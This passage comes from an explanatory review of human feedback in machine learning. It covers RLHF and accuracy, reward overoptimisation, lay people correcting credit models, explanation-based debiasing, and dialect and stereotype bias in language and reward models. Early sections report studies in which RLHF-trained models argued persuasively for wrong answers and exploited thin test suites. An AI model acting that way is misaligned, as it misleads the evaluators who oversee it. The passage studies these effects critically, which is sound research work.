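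Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward, which rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the language model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on the full passage.

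This undermines the claim that standard RLHF taught the model to mislead. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had restricted the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text either. But they don't mention the restriction in their paper, and Chandna and colleagues point out that the earlier judges had other help assessing the arguments.

The original measurements of people are still informative, because the evaluators did accept more wrong answers when neither the model nor the reward model had the evidence. A developer might face the same situation when asking a model about events that its training data don't cover.

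Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it's unknown whether people find the repaired model's errors easier or harder to spot. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue more persuasively for its remaining mistakes. They also didn't retrain the programming model. The code for that model cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions. They would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

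### Automatic checks and AI feedback as substitutes

Wen and colleagues also retrained their models with a reward for being correct. The question-answering model earned the reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every official test (34 per problem on average). Accuracy improved on both tasks, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after the original training. Approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model's explanations were unconvincing, since the reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

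The question-answering comparison unfairly favours the automatic check, which had the correct answer, while the reward models didn't even have the passage. In Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment, a reward model trained on human preferences raised accuracy considerably without an answer key. Nobody compared the two kinds of reward under those repaired conditions, so the experiments don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by relying on preferences.

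Both versions of the programming model were trained on automatic tests, with no human judgement in the reward, although the result is often read as evidence against human feedback. Only the version with two easy tests misled people. An automatic check that covers too little of the task can therefore be as easy to exploit as a hurried rater.

For some tasks, the available automatic measures are worse than human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. They generated many summaries, picked the top scorer on each measure and asked raters to judge the picks. As the number of summaries to choose from grew, ROUGE's picks stopped improving sooner, and raters liked the best of them much less than the reward model's. ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries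 from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the preference-trained model.

AI feedback can replace many individual human judgements. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote rubrics describing good and bad ways to refuse a request, and GPT-4 classified answers according to them. OpenAI used these classifications as an extra reward during RLHF. People still decided what counted as a good refusal. This part of the training concerned safety, so it provides little evidence about whether AI feedback makes answers more accurate.

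Replacing human raters with a model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a reward model labelled all the comparisons without human inconsistency, and quality still rose and then fell. An AI judge trained on people's preferences may also rate assertive answers more highly, as people do.

### Where human feedback still adds accuracy

Human judgement is most useful when a person can check an answer quickly and a program can't. A Reddit post is short enough for a rater to read in full and compare with its summary. The raters in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment found real improvements in accuracy, and none of the automatic measures tested was as good a guide as human judgement. Avoiding popular misconceptions may be similar, since a rater can look up a short factual claim.

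Automatic checks are a better source of reward than human feedback for mathematics with known answers and programs with thorough tests. People can still contribute by writing the tests, because a test for an unusual case improves the reward for every program the model writes. RLHF added almost nothing to GPT-4's scores on exam questions, so a developer who wants higher scores on similar questions would do better to improve the original training.

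Long documents and complex programs are the hardest to evaluate. Even before RLHF, Wen and colleagues' evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of two-choice questions about a long passage. A reward model trained on such hurried judgements would learn little about which answers are correct but could learn a lot about which arguments are persuasive. Giving evaluators more time would help, and AI tools that split a task into parts, write tests or point out possible errors might help too. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on such tools hasn't tested them on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

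## Do lay people's corrections make a classifier fairer?

Repayment records show whether a lender's forecast was right, but not whether it was fair to consider car ownership. People who might apply for a loan can give an opinion on that. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) collected such opinions from members of the public and retrained a credit model on them.

### Feedback on loan decisions

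The model was XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, trained on 70,000 past loans described by 49 features, including gender, marital status and age. In the first study, 58 people with no background in AI saw the model's decisions on 1,000 new applications and the weight it gave each feature. They had 20 minutes to mark decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 of them also changed the weights. The participants didn't see how their feedback affected the model.

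The researchers added each application that people had marked to the training data. They kept the model's decision as the label if people had marked it "fair" and reversed it if they had marked it "unfair", so a refused applicant whose decision was marked "unfair" became an example the model should approve. Where people had supplied feature weights, the researchers entered them in XGBoost's setting for these. They then tested the retrained models on 30,000 other loans.

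The table shows the results of pooling everyone's feedback. The approval ratio is the least favoured group's approval rate divided by the most favoured group's, so 1 means demographic parity. Taka and colleagues count a ratio above 0.8 as fair. Consistency measures individual fairness and is higher when similar applicants get the same decision.

| Pooled feedback | Accuracy | Consistency | Approval ratio: gender | Marital status | Age |
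|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| All marks | 66.1% | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| "Unfair" marks only | 65.0% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Marks and weights | 65.5% | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Every approval ratio improved, but none reached 0.8. The gaps between groups in approval rates for people who would repay also shrank, by 2 to 15% of their original size. Individual fairness hardly changed on the consistency measure and got slightly worse on the Theil index.

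Random mistakes could produce gains of this size. Suppose a model approves 50% of men and 38% of women, a ratio of 0.76, and coin tosses then replace 5% of its decisions. The approval rates become 50% and 38.6%, and the ratio rises to 0.77. Gaps in error rates shrink by 5%, and accuracy falls from 66.6% to 65.8%. These figures are close to the real ones, although nobody in the example judged fairness. Taka and colleagues didn't retrain the model with the same number of labels reversed at random, so the first study can't show that the content of people's judgements mattered.

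They also built a separate model for each participant, adding that person's judgements one at a time. Scores fluctuated with each judgement, so the reported figures are averages over the models from every step. More than half of the participants improved the approval ratio for gender, and about a quarter made it worse. The odds gap averages the differences between groups in approval rates for repayers and for defaulters. Almost everyone improved it for gender, but most people worsened it for marital status and age. The participants' own age, gender and ethnicity didn't explain whose judgements made the model fairer or less fair.

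The weights people chose may explain why the result for gender was different. On average, participants cut the weight of gender by 73% but raised that of age by 63% and that of marital status by 134%. They adjusted car ownership most often, with 39 people changing its weight and an average cut of 63%. Neither standard fairness measures nor the repayment data would have revealed this objection to using car ownership.

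### Letting people see the effects

In the second study, the model retrained after each piece of feedback. The 66 participants saw 100 applications and could mark decisions only as unfair, change the weights, or do both. They could watch the model's accuracy, approval ratios and odds gaps change, and could undo their last step.

| Pooled feedback | Accuracy | Approval ratio: gender | Marital status | Age | Odds gap: gender | Marital status | Age |
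|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| "Unfair" marks | 69.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Marks and weights | 68.0% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Pooling the feedback mostly made this model less fair by its own measures, and consistency also fell slightly. Taka and colleagues write that the approval ratio for gender stayed above 0.8, but it fell to 0.78 with weights included. The two studies used different training samples and started from different levels of fairness, so the difference in their results doesn't show that seeing the effects made people's corrections worse.

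The single-user models did better on age by only some measures. On average, their odds gap for age shrank by 5 to 7%, but their approval ratio for age got worse by about 6 to 7%. The two measures may have moved in opposite directions because the first uses differences and the second a ratio. For example, if a model that approves 50% of one group and 34% of another becomes stricter and approves 40% and 25%, the difference narrows from 16 points to 15, but the ratio falls from 0.68 to about 0.63.

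Another problem with pooling was that the data contained repeated applications with conflicting labels, because everyone saw the applications in the same order and many people judged the same ones. As with a single reward model, this turned disagreements between people into noise. The participants also disagreed about the goal. When asked beforehand what fairness in lending meant, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, 25 chose not disadvantaging protected groups disproportionately, and 9 chose treating similar people similarly.

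### Good decisions about individuals can widen a group gap

A reviewer who reads one application at a time can't see a group's approval rate. In the lending example from the first section, the first rule approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, which gave approval rates of 56% in group A and 38% in group B. A reviewer with perfect judgement who approved every repayer the rule refused would add 12 approvals in group A and 6 in group B. Each correction would be right, but the approval rates would become 68% and 44%, and the gap would grow from 18 points to 24.

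A reviewer who reversed half of all refusals at random would bring the rates to 78% and 69%, halving the gap. A change in demographic parity is therefore poor evidence of how well people judged the cases. Retraining makes the result even harder to predict, because the model applies what it learns from a few corrected applications to thousands that no reviewer read.

Showing people group statistics is one remedy, but it makes the task harder. Participants in Taka and colleagues' second study rated the task as mentally demanding, and 35 of them said they had judged fairness by looking through applications and using their intuition. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked lay people about individual rather than group fairness because answers about groups would depend more on participants' mathematical ability and on how much they had to keep in mind.

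### Why no feedback can satisfy every measure

Even a reviewer who could see every statistic would have to choose between fairness measures. When groups repay at different rates, equalised odds generally conflicts with demographic parity, as in the lending example, and with a third measure, predictive parity, which requires approved applicants in every group to be equally likely to repay.

Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the approval rate among its repayers and f the approval rate among its defaulters. Approved repayers then make up p × t of the group, and approved defaulters make up (1 − p) × f. Dividing one by the other gives

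approved repayers / approved defaulters = p / (1 − p) × t / f

Equalised odds gives both groups the same t and f, and so the same t/f. If p differs, the left-hand side must differ. In the example, t/f is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Group A has 1.5 × 4 = 6 approved repayers for each approved defaulter, while group B has (30/70) × 4, or about 1.7. An approved applicant therefore has an 86% chance of repaying in group A and a 63% chance in group B. Leaving aside a lender who approves no repayers, these chances can be equal under equalised odds only if the groups repay at the same rate or the lender approves no defaulters.

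A lender can combine demographic parity with predictive parity only by giving up equalised odds. Suppose it approves 20 people in each group, of whom 18 would repay. The approval rates match, and 90% of the approved applicants in each group would repay. But the lender has approved 18 of the 60 people who would repay in group A (30%) and 18 of the 30 in group B (60%). Unless it approves no one, a lender can meet all three standards only if the groups repay at the same rate.

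No set of corrections can remove this conflict between fairness standards, because it follows mathematically from who repays. Developers can use people's feedback to decide which standard to give up. In Taka and colleagues' first study, the gap in approval rates between men and women who repaid shrank in all three pooled models, while the gap in predictive parity grew only slightly, from 0.02 to at most 0.03.

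### Correcting the model's reasons

A person who objects to a model's use of gender can say so more directly than by reversing decisions. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a procedure called CAIPI that lets users correct a model's explanation as well as its answer. It works in a loop:

1. The program trains a model on a small set of labelled examples.
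2. It picks an unlabelled example that should be informative, usually one on which the model is unsure.
3. It shows the user the model's prediction and an explanation, such as the words or features that counted most.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but rests on something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. If both are right, the user does nothing.
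5. For each marked part, the program makes copies of the example in which that part has a random or substituted value and the label stays the same.
6. It adds the example and any copies to the training data, retrains the model and starts again.

The copies weaken the link between the irrelevant feature and the label. If a classifier uses grass to recognise cows, the user marks the grass, and the copies added to the training data show the same cow on other backgrounds.

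In *FairCaipi*, Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023) instead had the user look for biased explanations, meaning those in which being a woman was a reason for refusing credit or being a man was a reason for granting it. When the user finds one, the program adds a copy of the applicant with the opposite gender and the same label. The data then contain a man and a woman with identical finances and the same outcome, which makes gender less useful for predicting the outcome.

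They tested this on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 people, in which 72% of the men and 65% of the women have good credit. The model was a random forest, another method that combines decision trees. It began with 550 labelled examples and went through the loop 100 times, with about 35 corrected labels and 30 corrected explanations. The comparison method, Reweighing, weights the training examples so that gender and credit rating are unrelated. The table gives the differences between women and men, where 0 is ideal. The odds figure averages the difference in approval rates among good risks and the difference among bad risks.

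| Measure | Untreated model | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.089 | −0.045 | 0.000 |
| Equalised odds | −0.157 | −0.091 | −0.182 |
| Predictive parity | −0.032 | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

Reweighing achieved exactly the parity it is designed to produce, but its odds gap was larger than the untreated model's. FairCaipi improved all three fairness measures without fully satisfying any of them.

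These figures come from one dataset and a test set of only 300 people. If the test set had the same mix as the whole dataset, it contained about 33 women with bad credit. FairCaipi's largest gain was in approval rates for people with bad credit, where the gap between women and men fell from 26 points to 15. Different decisions for about four of those women could account for that drop. Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from the extra labelled examples that FairCaipi collected during its 100 rounds.

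No people took part either. A program played the user, with access to the true labels and a fixed rule for spotting biased explanations. Heidrich and colleagues acknowledge that FairCaipi doesn't need human feedback when those labels are available. They didn't compare it with deleting the gender column, which would also stop the model from using gender directly. Neither method deals with proxies. If the model infers gender from occupation, its explanation will list occupation, and a user who looks only for gender will find nothing wrong. Heidrich and colleagues expect FairCaipi to fail in such cases.

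Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues also simulated users when they tested CAIPI on photographs in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026). They trained classifiers to label the person in a picture as male or female, and in the copies they altered everything outside the person's outline, which they treated as irrelevant. With one copy per example, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.4%, or about two fewer errors on the 257 test images, and women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.8%. Making five copies of examples on which the model was already confident made it focus much better on the person, but accuracy fell to 66.1%. The outlines included clothing, so the corrections couldn't discourage stereotypes about dress.

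Real users seem able to correct explanations well when there is a clear right answer. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) had 713 people check whether a box enclosed a blurred face and move it if it didn't. The corrections were generally good, and the order in which people saw the model's errors made little difference. Deciding whether occupation is a fair reason for a prediction or a stand-in for gender is harder.

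### Editing explanations in words

*InterFair* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022) let people comment on a model's reasons in ordinary language. The model predicted people's professions from short biographies. It scored every word on how much the word helped to predict the profession and, separately, on how much it revealed gender. A user could then write, for example, that Angela Lindvall is a woman's name.

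GPT-3 translated the comment into a high or low gender score for particular words, and the program blended these with the model's own scores:

new score = α × model's score + (1 − α) × user's score

where α sets how much the model's score counts. In one version, the program then reduced the influence of words with high gender scores on the prediction. In a second, more effective version, it adjusted the model's internal state for that biography until the state fitted the new scores. The model's parameters stayed frozen in both, so this is a test of feedback without retraining.

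Majumder and colleagues had ten people work with 500 biographies. They measured bias by how well a separate program could detect gender from the words in the explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. When users had to leave the prediction unchanged, bias fell from 0.38 to between 0.30 and 0.33, which the paper reports as a 5 to 8% reduction, and accuracy stayed at 80.1%. When users could also change predictions that seemed wrong, accuracy rose to between 83.9% and 85.2%, while bias fell to 0.33 with the better of the two versions and stayed at 0.38 with the other.

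Accuracy rose because a person who reads a biography can often tell what its subject does for a living, so the users were in effect helping to answer the test questions. Majumder and colleagues don't report how accurate the users would have been without the model. They didn't store the feedback, so a user who corrected an error in one biography had to correct it again in the next. The bias score describes the words in an explanation, and they don't report whether the gap between the model's error rates for men and women narrowed.

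### Asking people about rules instead of cases

Asking people to judge a rule that covers many cases avoids some of the difficulty of judging single decisions. In *Humans as Mitigators of Biases in Risk Prediction via Field Studies*, Wang, Mishra and Mishra extracted the eight most important rules from a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, such as being under 31 with two or more previous convictions. They turned each rule into a profile and asked 100 people who had served on juries to rate the risk. They gave more weight to answers from people who scored higher on a test of openness to experience.

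The researchers then kept only the two rules on which the jurors' ranking and the model's ranking differed least. Black defendants' rate of favourable predictions rose from 56% to 81% of white defendants' rate, while AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.64. In a similar study with 48 loan underwriters, young applicants' rate of favourable predictions rose from zero to 80% of older applicants' rate, while AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

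These changes are much larger than those Taka and colleagues found, but the jurors' judgement may not have caused them. A model with two rules can make fewer distinctions than one with eight, and Wang and colleagues didn't test a model with two rules chosen without human help. The fairer model also still used race explicitly, since one of its two rules applied to white people with fewer than two previous convictions.

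No direct repeat of Taka and colleagues' experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026, and the nearest studies changed the users or the kind of feedback. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues asked 35 healthcare experts to guide a program that generates artificial patient records for groups with too few real ones. The experts' guidance reduced this shortage without lowering the model's accuracy. But the participants weren't lay people, and having more records for a group doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Commercial software also offers little support for this kind of feedback. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reviewed tools that automatically build models for human resources and found none that prompted users to re-examine biased results or retrain with different fairness priorities.

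In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training wrote their own fairness criteria for a credit model. One participant's criterion was the approval rate among foreign workers who had good credit but had fallen behind on payments in the past. A program can calculate that rate over a whole dataset, so the participant had set a standard for a group without inferring it from single decisions. Luo and colleagues used the criteria to assess a finished model, but a developer could also use them as training targets. If two people's criteria conflicted, as equalised odds and predictive parity do, the developer would still have to choose between them.

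## Does preference training reduce social bias in language models?

Raters comparing two chatbot answers can reject one that insults a group, so preference training could make a language model less biased without anyone choosing a formal definition of fairness, such as equalised odds or predictive parity. The early evidence was not encouraging, since InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

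The effect of preference training may depend on whether the bias is overt or covert. Overt bias appears when the text names a group, for example when a model agrees that Black people are lazy. Covert bias appears when only an indirect sign, such as dialect, suggests the group. RLHF changes only what raters reward or penalise, so it should suppress the stereotypes they notice and dislike, and leave the others roughly as they were.

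### Small models that learned to say yes

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) followed four open models through each stage of training. The models were small even for 2024, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, and all learned from the same set of about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then trained one copy with a reward model and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

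| Test | Result after all the training | Step with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with 1,152 stereotyped statements | Rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT |
| Failing to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (reward model) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both steps helped |
| Choosing the true answer on TruthfulQA | Accuracy fell by 25% on average | SFT |
| Writing toxic continuations | Hardly changed | Neither |
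| Revealing details the user had asked it to keep private | Rose by 12% on average | Preference training |

Only moral judgement clearly improved, with about 31% fewer misses on average. Li and colleagues suggest that the dataset, especially its helpfulness comparisons, made the models more likely to agree with whatever a user says, a form of sycophancy. They did not test this explanation.

A simpler explanation may be that the models became more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In the stereotype test, the model had to say whether it agreed with each statement, so "yes" always counted as bias. In the moral test, it had to say whether an action was wrong, and every action was, so "yes" always counted as good judgement. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more moral. Adding harmless actions to the moral test, and statements that deny a stereotype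 to the stereotype test, would show whether the models' judgements had changed or only their tendency to say "yes".

The results are also better evidence about SFT than about preference comparisons. SFT teaches a model to copy the preferred answers, including their faults, and never shows it the rejected ones. In this dataset, 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Copying the preferred answers slightly increased toxicity. Training on the comparisons then reduced it, because raters had noticed the toxicity and usually rejected the more toxic answer.

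Li and colleagues expected larger models to follow the same trends, but at least one larger model became much more favourable towards a group after training with human feedback.

### Stereotypes that appear only through dialect

Sociolinguists have long used the "matched guise" technique, in which listeners hear similar speech in two languages or dialects and judge the speaker's character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", which becomes "I am so happy" in the translation. The test then works in three steps:

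1. The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be".
2. They record the probability that the model gives to each of a list of adjectives as the next word.
3. They compare the probabilities after the two versions. Since race is never mentioned and the meaning is the same, any difference comes from the dialect.

They also used 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect, because speakers of different dialects often write about different topics, and found similar results. To measure overt bias, they asked about African Americans by name.

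To study the effect of human feedback, they compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without such feedback. The table shows the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans or with the dialect. Favourability is the average rating that people gave those adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
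|---|---|---|
| The group's name | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| The dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations improved greatly, while the change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. The covert comparison rests on only 18 measurements. If half came from each model, the data are compatible with a change anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.6. Human feedback may therefore have improved the covert associations a little, but by less than half as much as the overt ones.

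Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. The gap between overt and covert favourability more than doubled, from 0.9 to 2.1 points, but it grew because overt associations became more favourable. Training that removed overt bias and didn't affect covert bias would produce the same figures, so "conceal" is an interpretation. The comparison also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the supervised fine-tuning that came with it.

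Further tests in the paper count against the objection that the models are biased against any unusual spelling or grammar. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for the immediate future, evoked the stereotypes by themselves, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. A general bias against dialects or non-standard English did not adequately explain the results.

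Dialect also affected decisions. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the conviction rate across the tested models was 68.7% for texts in African American English and 62.1% for texts in Standard American English. For a defendant who had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Most of these models had no training with human feedback, so the feedback didn't create the prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues think the models picked it up from the web. They think developers and raters then removed much of the overt racism but missed the covert kind because people generally don't know about it.

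Newer models also respond differently to dialect and to a stated identity, though not always as these results would suggest. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 to complete 2,219 Wikipedia sentences from their openings. In some versions, the user claimed to be Black, white or Singaporean. In others, the user did not state an identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

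Qwen never refused, but Gemma sometimes evaded requests, for instance by asking for the full prompt. It did so more often when the user gave a biography, and most often when the user claimed to be Black. Gemma evaded 630 requests with a Black biography and 848 across the two other stated identities. With no biography, it evaded 95 requests in standard English and 116 in African American English. The dialect prompts therefore seem to have met less evasion than the Black biography mainly because they had no biography, although Haq and Saldías call the difference a "dialect jailbreak" because dialect seemed to get past the model's safety training. Outright refusals on policy grounds were rare, with 38 in the whole experiment.

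Users who said they were Black therefore received worse service in this experiment, even though human feedback had made GPT-3.5's overt descriptions of Black people more flattering. Compared with the original Wikipedia text, answers to users who wrote in dialect were slightly more negative than answers to white users, while answers to users who said they were Black were slightly less negative. Both differences were under 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment tested only finished models, so it does not show what preference training contributed. It also does not show how the models treat native speakers' own writing, because the researchers wrote the dialect prompts with help from a language model.

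### Dialect and stereotypes in reward models

A reward model passes on the raters' judgements to the language model, so researchers can look for bias in the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. Reward models match some groups' opinions better than others' and also score some groups' language less accurately.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The test was then repeated with the prompts and answers machine-translated into African American Language, also called African American English. Every model chose the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. For example, when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one model scored a refusal higher, but when the question dropped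 the word "is", it scored an answer revealing the PIN higher. A likely cause is that preference datasets contain little text in the dialect.

The evidence that reward models penalise African American Language itself is weaker. All 17 models scored answers machine-translated into the dialect lower than the originals. But on 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. Both tests have flaws. The machine translations may have sounded unnatural, since speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of one part of the method at only 3 out of 5. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models don't normally score.

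Reward models also gave higher scores to answers in standard English when the user had written in dialect. Mire and colleagues treat this as steering the conversation towards white norms. Yet they cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Imitating users' dialect could therefore make a chatbot worse for them, so a developer would have to ask them which they prefer.

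*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examines stereotypes instead of dialect. It tests 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models trained with DPO, which can also serve as reward models. Each model scored two continuations of a short text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. The paper reports log-odds, which the table converts into percentages for Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model. A model with no preference between the two continuations would score 50%.

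| Stereotypes about | Number of pairs | Continuation against the stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All four | 2,123 | 49% |

The total looks almost perfectly neutral because opposite biases cancel out. The figure for religion is based on only 78 pairs and could be due to chance. The gender result is typical, as 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse. On race, seven leaned towards stereotypes and seven leaned against them.

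A reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, is only a rough sign of whether it avoids stereotypes about race, and no assurance that it avoids them about gender. Among the 24 models with published scores, better scores correlated with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37, which was not statistically significant and disappeared when models trained with DPO were excluded. The correlation for race disappeared among models built on the same family of base models, so it may reflect the choice of base model rather than the quality of the preference data.

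Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a model to favour irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotyped but coherent one in 56% of pairs, while four other leading models chose the coherent sentence in 87–95% of pairs. If a developer used InternLM2-7B to pick the best of several answers, it might pick irrelevant ones. However, the behaviour largely disappeared when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation.

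Two tests of the same bias can disagree. A reward model called ArmoRM showed almost no gender bias when Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed only the pronoun in sentences about people's occupations. Yet it favoured gender stereotypes in the continuation test more often than the other four models they studied closely, so a developer who ran only the pronoun test would have missed this bias.

### What raters can't see in a single comparison

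A rater normally compares two answers to the same prompt. If one contains a slur, the rater can choose the other, and training on enough such choices will teach the model to avoid slurs. A difference in how the model treats two groups is harder to catch because the rater would have to compare answers to different prompts.

The trial experiment shows how hard it is to detect bias from individual answers. Most defendants in both groups were convicted, 68.7% in one and 62.1% in the other, so no single verdict is evidence of prejudice. Someone reading unrelated cases would need more than 400 from each group before the 6.6-point gap was twice its standard error. Raters don't keep such a tally, and the answers they see usually respond to many different users on many topics.

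Open-ended answers raise the same difficulty. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked about the role of a "male change management executive" and then a female one. The model described the man's job mainly as managing organisational change, but called the woman an "inclusion champion" who ensured that female voices were heard. A rater might accept either answer alone, because the stereotype is obvious only when the two are compared.

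Reward training adds to the problem because it uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore add 5 points to every answer for men and none to answers for women, and its training would not prevent this.

Demir and colleagues looked for such shifts in Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's or subject's race or gender, and had a language model answer both. They then scored each answer that didn't mention race or gender under both prompts. The score was higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. The table shows the average differences.

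| Prompt the answer was written for | Extra score when the prompt says "white" or "male" |
|---|---|
| White | 0.331 |
| Black | 0.153 |
| Male | 0.379 |
| Female | 0.088 |

The average advantage of about 0.24 has no direct effect on what a language model learns, because a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels out in the RLHF solution. GRPO, the training algorithm in this experiment, also removes the constant because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

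The difference between the rows doesn't cancel. An answer written for the white prompt scores 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the Black one, while an answer written for the Black prompt scores only 0.153 points higher. The first answer's lead over the second is therefore 0.178 points larger under the white prompt. At the RLHF optimum with β = 0.1, for example, this would multiply the odds of giving the "white" answer instead of the "Black" one by exp(0.178/0.1), or about 6, under the white prompt relative to the Black one. For gender, the difference is 0.291 and the factor is about 18. A small reward for tailoring answers to race or gender can produce very different answers, even though the reward model never compares the two groups.

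Demir and colleagues began with a small Qwen model fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts without any people in them, so that it treated social groups almost alike. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful but, as predicted, also widened the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. AI judges found that the answers also differed more between groups in advice and tone, and commented more often on the person's race or gender. Yet the trained model scored as less biased than the starting model on BBQ, a popular multiple-choice test of stereotypes.

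### Training on pairs of prompts

To correct this, a developer has to put the missing comparison into training. Demir and colleagues tried several ways to do this, using pairs of prompts where race or gender should make no difference. Pushing the model towards the same next word under both prompts worked well on yes-or-no questions but poorly on longer answers, which began alike and then diverged. The executive example came from a model trained that way.

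Their best method compares scores instead of words. Let x be the prompt about a woman and x′ the same prompt about a man, and let y and y′ be the model's answers to them. A program rewrites y′ to be about a woman by swapping words such as "he" and "she", and the reward model scores it under x alongside y. The penalty is

½ × (average score of y under x − average score of rewritten y′ under x)²

plus the same expression with the roles of x and x′ reversed. Scoring both sets of answers under one prompt cancels any constant that the reward model adds to that prompt. What remains is a difference between the answers themselves. If the model gives women vaguer advice, for example, its answers for men should score higher after rewriting, and training will reduce the gap.

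The method produced the most even-handed answers, according to the AI judges, and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. It slowed the growth of the gap in yes-or-no decisions but didn't stop it. When the training data also included prompts where race or gender does matter, such as a request for notable female filmmakers, that gap ended as large as under ordinary training. The model also answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer was to treat groups differently. The judges' individual ratings were noisy, with only fair agreement beyond chance. The word-swapping program can't handle names or dialect, so the method addresses differences linked to stated race or gender but not covert ones.

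It also requires someone to decide when a person's race or gender should matter. Demir and colleagues worked with experts to write a policy, had an AI model apply it to about 2,600 pairs of prompts, and classified either kind of answer as acceptable for 466 of them. Preference comparisons don't contain these decisions, because raters never see the second prompt.

### When preferences reduce bias

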